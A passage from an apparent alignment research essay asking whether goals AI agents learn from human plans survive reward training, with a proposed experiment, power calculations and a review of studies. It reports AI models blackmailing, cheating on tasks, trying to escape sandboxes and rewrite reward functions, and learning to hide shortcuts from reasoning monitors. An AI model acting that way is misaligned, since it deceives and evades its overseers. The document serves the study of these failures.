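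In conversation, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and a stated preference for following rules over making a profit, so asking about its goals would not have detected the change. This suggests that a few revealing steps in task plans could matter more than a large amount of earlier text about values, at least on tasks similar to those in the plans.

### Good conduct and good reasons

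Character training lets researchers compare showing a model what to do with also showing it why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from blackmailing people or sabotaging rivals in tests. The researchers had Claude generate thousands of similar scenarios and kept the responses in which the assistant behaved well. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these responses reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the tests.

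They then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in these responses too, but it was more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice. Training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent. Dataset size doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the pattern was similar in a subset of comparisons that used exactly 8,000 transcripts each.

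In a quite different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice matched the results of about 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the tests. The result depended on the final stage of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent.

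These results are good evidence that demonstrations with reasons teach more than demonstrations of conduct alone. It is less clear that the demonstrations gave the model a new aim. They may have taught it to discuss the ethics of a situation before acting, a habit that would help it in this kind of test. The data also differ from human-written task decompositions in that models wrote them and they are about ethics. A clinic manager's reason for running both booking systems for a month is usually practical, and training on practical reasons may not affect behavior on other tasks as training on ethical ones apparently does.

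Kutasov and colleagues also think the original misconduct came from pre-training. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so they think that in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what pre-training had taught it to expect of AIs, much of it from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent.

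The name effect suggests an easy check for any agent. If the agent keeps the phone line open under its usual name but closes the line when the prompt gives the agent another name, the aim probably comes from character training. If the name makes no difference, the aim could come from either pre-training or the plans.

### Traits that pass from one model to the next

A model trained on model-written plans may also get its aims from the model that wrote them. Companies often train a new model on the reasoning and answers that led an earlier model to succeed at a task. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that traits can pass between generations this way without anyone deciding that they should. In an experiment it describes, researchers told a model to look for special-case tricks that would pass a test without solving the problem. They kept only the reasoning traces from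 runs in which the model had not used a trick, and trained another model on them without the original instruction. That model was still inclined to use tricks, plausibly because the first model had considered them in its reasoning. Dixit found something similar when filtering harmful steps out of trajectories.

Forethought expects that developers can usually correct a specific, easily noticed behaviour with new training data, but that broad attitudes and goals may be much harder to change. If so, an agent trained on model-written clinic plans could care about patients because the model that wrote the plans did. That model might have got this aim from its own character training, so a human-like aim could reach the agent through several models without any input from a clinic manager.

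### A proposal for separating the sources

To tell these sources apart, we need to train a model where two purposes lead to the same steps, then test it where they lead to different ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known example. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Tests with the coin in its usual place could not have revealed this.

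The following design is a proposal, not a report of an experiment. Researchers would collect a few thousand human-written plans for moving services online, in clinics, libraries, housing offices and so on. The writers' purpose would be access, meaning that everybody can still use the service. The same steps should fit a second purpose equally well, that of saving staff time. The researchers would then train copies of one base model on different versions of the plans:

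| Version | Who wrote the steps | Purpose given in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| True purpose | People | Access |
| No purpose | People, same steps | None |
| Substituted purpose | People, same steps | Saving staff time |
| Model-written | A model, for the same tasks | Access |

Another copy of the model would get no plans, only the general instruction training that every copy needs to respond to requests. This copy would show what the model does from pre-training alone. The experiment leaves out character training because it starts from a base model. The researchers could repeat it with a finished assistant to see whether character training outweighs the plans.

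The purpose has to appear in the text that the model learns to write, not in the prompt. Otherwise the model might learn to serve whatever purpose a prompt gives it without acquiring a standing aim. For the same reason, the test prompts would assign a job without giving a purpose.

Each test scenario should offer a choice between serving access and saving staff time. The usual next step should serve access in half of the scenarios and save staff time in the other half. In the clinic's broken-line case, for example, the usual step is to close the line, which would hurt patients. In another scenario, the usual step is to run both systems for a month, which would protect a few patients who still need the phone, while stopping early would save staff time. An agent that always took the usual step would choose access 50 per cent of the time overall, but only in the scenarios where the usual step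 serves access. The earlier table of predictions for the clinic can supply further scenarios.

### How many scenarios and training runs

Suppose the true-purpose version would choose access in 70 per cent of all possible scenarios of this kind and the no-purpose version in 50 per cent. The experiment should have a good chance, conventionally 80 per cent, of detecting that difference, with no more than a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of scenarios needed for each version is approximately

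$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.21 + 0.25)}{0.04} \approx 90$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. Smaller differences need far more scenarios. Telling 60 per cent from 50 per cent, for example, takes about 380 scenarios for each version.

The scenarios also have to be independent. Nine scenarios, each worded in ten ways, would give 90 results, but an agent that closes the line in one wording will often close it in the others. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 90 results provide only about as much information as 16 independent ones.

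The simple calculation accounts for chance variation in which scenarios the researchers pick, but not for variation between training runs. Suppose the true rate for a version varies between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points. With one run per version and 90 scenarios, the measured difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 13 points, so a true difference of 20 points could easily go undetected. Even an unlimited number of scenarios would only reduce the standard error to 11 points. With five runs per version and 180 scenarios, it falls to about 7 points, the figure the simple calculation assumed. Li and colleagues used four training runs in their main experiments, while Baines and colleagues mostly used one.

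### Reading the results

The table shows some possible patterns, as the percentage of scenarios in which each copy chooses access. The numbers are invented.

| No plans | True purpose | No purpose | Substituted purpose | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 50 | 30 | The purposes written in the plans supplied the aim |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | Pre-training supplied the aim, and the plans left it unchanged |
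| 70 | 70 | 70 | 40 | Pre-training supplied a default aim that a written purpose can override |
| 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 | The steps themselves passed on the aim |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | The copies take the usual step, if they choose access in only one half of the scenarios |

The first pattern would be the best evidence for the anchoring view. It would also be a warning, because the model would have adopted a substituted purpose as readily as the writers' own. The last pattern would support the step-copying view. A copy that consistently pursued something other than access or saving staff time, such as finishing quickly, would support the different-goal view. To detect this, the researchers should record what the choices have in common as well as count them.

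The model-written version needs a separate comparison with the true-purpose version. If the two score about the same, the result depends on the content of the plans, not on whether a person wrote them. If they differ, the model that wrote the plans may have passed on its own traits, or the two sets of plans may differ in quality.

Even if the first pattern appeared, thousands of sentences about patients without internet access could have made the model favour access generally, regardless of whether it learned to plan. To check, the researchers could train one copy on the purpose sentences without the steps and apply the formula that Baines and colleagues used for cheese. On the anchoring view, a model acquires the aims along with the competence, so combining the purpose sentences with the steps should add to the effect.

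### How the test could mislead

The copies may differ in ability, because a plan with its purpose removed is shorter and possibly harder to learn from. A copy that doesn't notice the broken phone line will close it whatever its aims are. The researchers should therefore compare the copies on ordinary tasks first. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) did this with science and programming questions for models trained on stories about well-behaved AIs, badly behaved AIs or neither. The researchers should also confirm that each copy can repair a phone line when told to, and separately analyse the scenarios in which it noticed the fault.

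An agent might also recognise that it is being tested. A scenario with one obviously kind option and one obviously callous one looks like a test, and a model may choose the kind option because that is how such stories usually go. OpenAI says its own experiment did not control for this kind of awareness. In this experiment, a model trained on plans that mention vulnerable patients might become better at recognising the test without caring more about patients. It would help to place the choice within a long, dull task and to check whether the model's written reasoning mentions a test.

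The most serious problem is that the steps may reveal the purpose. Managers who want everybody to have access might schedule a slightly longer overlap between the two systems or survey patients before staff. The no-purpose version would then still contain the purpose, and the steps in the substituted-purpose version would conflict with its stated purpose. That could produce the fourth pattern in the table, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had learned the purpose from planning itself or from a few telling details. If 100 plans out of 5,000 clearly favoured one purpose, that would be 2 per cent, the same proportion that reversed the dispatcher's behaviour.

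A sensible first filter is to ask people to guess the purpose from the steps and discard plans where they do better than chance. This may not be enough, given how well Amram's base model detected intentions that other classifiers missed. The researchers could use the same method here and have the base model calculate the probability of each set of steps after a sentence about access and after one about saving staff time. They would keep only plans for which the two probabilities are nearly equal. They would also check the total difference across the whole collection, since clues too faint to notice in one plan can add up over thousands.

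## Checking whether the goals survive training for results

After training an agent to imitate people, developers usually train it further by rewarding it for results. An agent that learned from managers to keep the phone line open may lose that habit if closing the line earns more reward. Whatever keeps the agent's goals human-like must therefore still work during this later training.

### The penalty for moving away from imitation

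The usual safeguard is a KL penalty. Developers keep a copy of the model from before reward training and subtract from the reward an amount that grows as the model diverges from the copy. If $\beta$ is the copy, $\pi$ the model in training, $R$ the reward and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \beta)$$

$D$ is the divergence from the analysis of imitation training, but the model in training is now its first argument. In this order, $D$ heavily penalizes actions the copy would hardly ever take. Always taking an action that the copy takes with probability $p$ makes $D$ equal to $\log(1/p)$ nats, which is 0.7 for an action the copy takes half the time and 6.9 for one it takes once in a thousand.

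The weakness is that the copy can behave differently from the people it imitates. Suppose managers never lie to patients, but the copy lies 1 per cent of the time. An agent that also lies 1 per cent of the time has zero divergence from the copy and infinite divergence from the managers. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that the problem can be much worse in new situations.

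They analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives more weight to shorter programs. Take any hypothesis that fits the manager's record, and add a clause: once event $E$ happens, do whatever earns nearly the most reward. If $E$ has never happened, the record fits both versions equally well. The longer version needs some number of extra bits, $\Delta$, so the imitator must give it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. An agent that behaves like the longer version therefore diverges from the imitator $\xi$ by only a limited amount, here in bits:

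$$D(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d$$

$K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $x$. $U$ is the reward function, $c$ is a number that the search for a high-reward policy needs, and $d$ is a small constant. At the clinic, $E$ might be the first day without calls. If the additions came to 20 bits, the imitator would have to assign a probability of about one in a million to a manager who becomes ruthless on that day.

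The bound does not depend on the task's length, so an agent can incur this penalty once and then pursue reward for the rest of the task. Collecting more human data barely helps. Some simple events that had never happened will occur in the new data, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

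No neural network is an ideal imitator of this kind. The theorem shows that a high-reward policy with a modest penalty exists, but not that training would find it. Such a policy is harmful only if the reward poorly measures what people want.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues then looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and an agent trained by reward wrote the teacher's. Another model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received these scores as reward until the transcript reached 256 tokens. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation at either 10 or 20 nats, instead of using a penalty.

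The agents, playing a teacher, learned to say nothing. Silence tended to get an empty reply, which scored a neutral 0.5, and many empty turns fit into one transcript. With 20 nats, the agent also removed the blank lines between turns to fit in more. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's teaching better than this agent's in 89 per cent of the pairs of transcripts it compared.

An agent that stays within 10 nats of Mixtral can always do something that Mixtral would do only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but not of the people the model learned from.

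The agents used most of their divergence budget in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added little to the total. This looks related to inherited drift, since once a transcript contains several silent turns, Mixtral probably predicts that the same teacher will stay silent. A clinic agent might similarly be penalized for a few callous decisions early in a task and hardly at all for later ones. Silent turns were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to measure divergence over whole tasks instead of per token.

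The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem relies on behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple for a different reason. Cohen and colleagues would replace the copy with the cautious imitator described earlier, which hands decisions back when its candidate models of the person disagree. With high probability, it never assigns an action a higher probability than the person has of taking it, so an agent kept close to it also stays close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

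### Byrnes's choice between limited and ruthless

Byrnes doubts that human-like goals learned through imitation would last in a sufficiently capable AI. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that an AI can achieve impressive things in only two ways. It can imitate people, which keeps it about as humane as they are, or it can search for actions that bring about a desired future, which he calls consequentialism. He thinks that language models that keep relying on imitation will never get far beyond human-created data, so some other kind of AI will become superintelligent first, and that developers can only get language models that far by adding consequentialism. Either way, he expects the superintelligent AI to be ruthless by default, because a search for whatever works turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

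The argument has three main premises: that today's models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, that imitation cannot go far beyond human data, and that consequentialist search is ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

For the first premise, *Foom & Doom 2* gives a partly invented example. A model's chance of writing a difficult proof might be $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1 per cent after pre-training and 30 per cent after reward training. Pre-training multiplies the chance by $10^{47}$ and reward training by only 300. On a logarithmic scale, pre-training accounts for about 95 per cent of the improvement in this example, and Byrnes's overall estimate is 99 per cent.

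Even if that is right, it is weak evidence about whether goals survive. A factor of 300 is 5.7 nats, more than half the budget that was enough to silence the teacher. Reward training can contribute a small share of a model's ability and still change what the model does with it. Byrnes seems to agree, since he expects this training to make models more competent but also more prone to scheming. He calls this tradeoff an "exchange rate" and thinks developers could improve it by fixing faulty training tasks, but he does not know whether they could eliminate the added scheming.

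A reader objected that a consequentialist built on human imitation might have human-like goals, since people also invent things by pursuing consequences and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed virtual world and have to develop new sciences. Something has to select which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only consequentialism could do this reliably for so long. The influence of pre-training would fade over the centuries. This worry is reasonable for a process with no further human input, but developers can add human data or character training at any stage.

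### What 2026 did to the premises

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, with no human proof to copy. OpenAI published the proof along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

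This casts doubt on Byrnes's second premise, that language models cannot work things out far beyond what people have written. He could answer that reward training made the proof possible, but that would cast doubt on his first premise, at least as a description of the best models, and on his expectation that the decisive advance will come from a different kind of AI. He could also answer that one proof, however important, falls far short of centuries of progress in a sealed box. That seems right, and his choice between two routes to superintelligence still holds. But the proof makes the second route, through language models, look more likely than he thought.

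The third premise matters most for the anchoring view, and the evidence on it is mixed. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often agents cheat when a task gives them an opportunity. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time across 25 scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 per cent of the time, while models from several other developers had rates above 10 per cent. The low rates for Astra and Fable are hard to reconcile with models being ruthless whenever it benefits them, unless the models recognised the test. They are weaker evidence of what happens by default, because developers have worked hard to reduce cheating.

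ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese news report from 2026, describes an Anthropic test of what happens when reward training favours cheating. The company trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its sandbox, attack other organisations' systems and rewrite its own reward function. Before this training, the model did not behave this way to a similar degree. Anthropic had found cheating opportunities, broken tasks or other faults in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using.

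Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), however, describes the same model as no worse than the ordinary one on ethical tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it could be induced to misbehave on such tests when the prompt announced a grade and a grader was clearly visible. Reward training had apparently added a second way of behaving for graded work and left the first in place. This supports the anchoring view only a little, because an agent at work may treat almost any job as graded. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes real break-ins by the company's models during security tests partly to a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task".

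### Whether reward weakens human-like traits

Researchers who study personas disagree about what reward training does to the human-like characters from pre-training. The pessimists consider a model that reasons about as well as a very able person. Some of its attempts at a problem will be ordinary, and a few will be better than anything a person has written. They argue that the parts of the network that learned to predict people are most active in the ordinary attempts, because plenty of human text resembles them. Rewarding the best attempts therefore strengthens newer parts at the expense of the human-like ones. Stories about kind superintelligences don't solve this, they think, because people wrote those stories and they contain no superintelligent thinking.

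The optimists reply that reward mostly strengthens focus and diligence, weakens habits such as getting distracted, and builds skill in the subject being trained. Learning algebra doesn't give a model a new goal, so the motives from earlier training should persist. They worry, however, that relentless focus is typical of AI villains in fiction, and that rewarding it could also strengthen the other traits of those villains.

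A simplified calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a developer repeatedly keeps only the clinic agent's successful attempts and trains on them. Let $s_c$ be the success rate of attempts that show concern for patients, and $s_n$ the rate of those that don't. After $k$ rounds, the odds of concern are

$$\text{odds}_k = \text{odds}_0 \left(\frac{s_c}{s_n}\right)^k$$

If 90 per cent of attempts show concern at first, and these succeed 50 per cent of the time while the others succeed 55 per cent of the time, the share showing concern falls to about 57 per cent after 20 rounds. If the success rates are equal, the share stays the same. Training can therefore erode human-like traits when they reduce reward, even slightly, while a reward for the number of patients who manage to book would strengthen them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal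 framework for measuring such pressures in real training runs, which could replace much of this argument with data.

### Gains that lasted, and a penalty that hid the problem

The most direct evidence for persistence comes from Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the company's constitution, and then trained all four with reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better behaved remained better behaved than the others, and the reinforcement learning improved them further. But it rewarded harmless behaviour, which the earlier training also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

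In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI devoted 5 per cent of a model's reward training to realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. On 44 of 53 alignment tests, this model did better than one given the same amount of standard training, and its average score across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. It also held up better when the researchers later trained it to give bad medical advice. These results show that reward can build good traits alongside skill, but not that traits learned from imitation survive reward training that doesn't also reward them, because both models had reward training and the comparison doesn't include the model they started from.

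Imitation after pre-training has lasting effects on some models. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, attribute many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning. They traced two unwanted behaviors, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that had written the training answers. So if early traits persist, unwanted ones may persist too, including some that come from another model rather than from people.

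A training accident at Google shows how a developer could mistake a hidden problem for a solved one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs in the solutions accurately reflect the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

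In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made it stop mentioning them. The review *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's policy, which is to avoid training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning.

Even candid reasoning can be ambiguous. The same review quotes Gemini 4 Argon rejecting an act of sabotage because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model did the right thing, but its reason is closer to Byrnes's "it's bad to get caught" than to a norm against deception.

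### Repeating the tests before, during and after

A developer can test whether an agent's goals survive outcome training by saving copies of it before that training, at several points during it and at the end, then giving every copy the same tests with the same prompts and harness. The earlier clinic scenarios would work, with an added request to lie to patients and the same check that each copy noticed the fault.

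Every scenario needs one version that mentions a grade and one that doesn't. Suppose the agent keeps the phone line open for patients in 70 per cent of cases after imitation. After outcome training, it does so in 69 per cent of ungraded cases and 40 per cent of graded ones. The aim has survived in the ungraded cases and weakened in the graded ones, but averaging the two figures would make this look like a small decline in both.

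The developer also needs a comparison agent that has the same outcome training but never saw the human plans. If its score rises from 50 per cent to the same 69 per cent as the first agent's, the rewards alone were enough to produce the final behaviour, and the first agent's steady score is no evidence that the plans' influence lasted. The scores should be based on what the agents do. Their written reasoning can help explain a result, but after Google's accident the developer cannot assume that agents that mention shortcuts less often also take fewer of them.

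Testing during training is more practical than waiting until the end because the developer can still go back. ITmedia reports that in February 2026 Anthropic saw signs of cheating while training Claude Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training.
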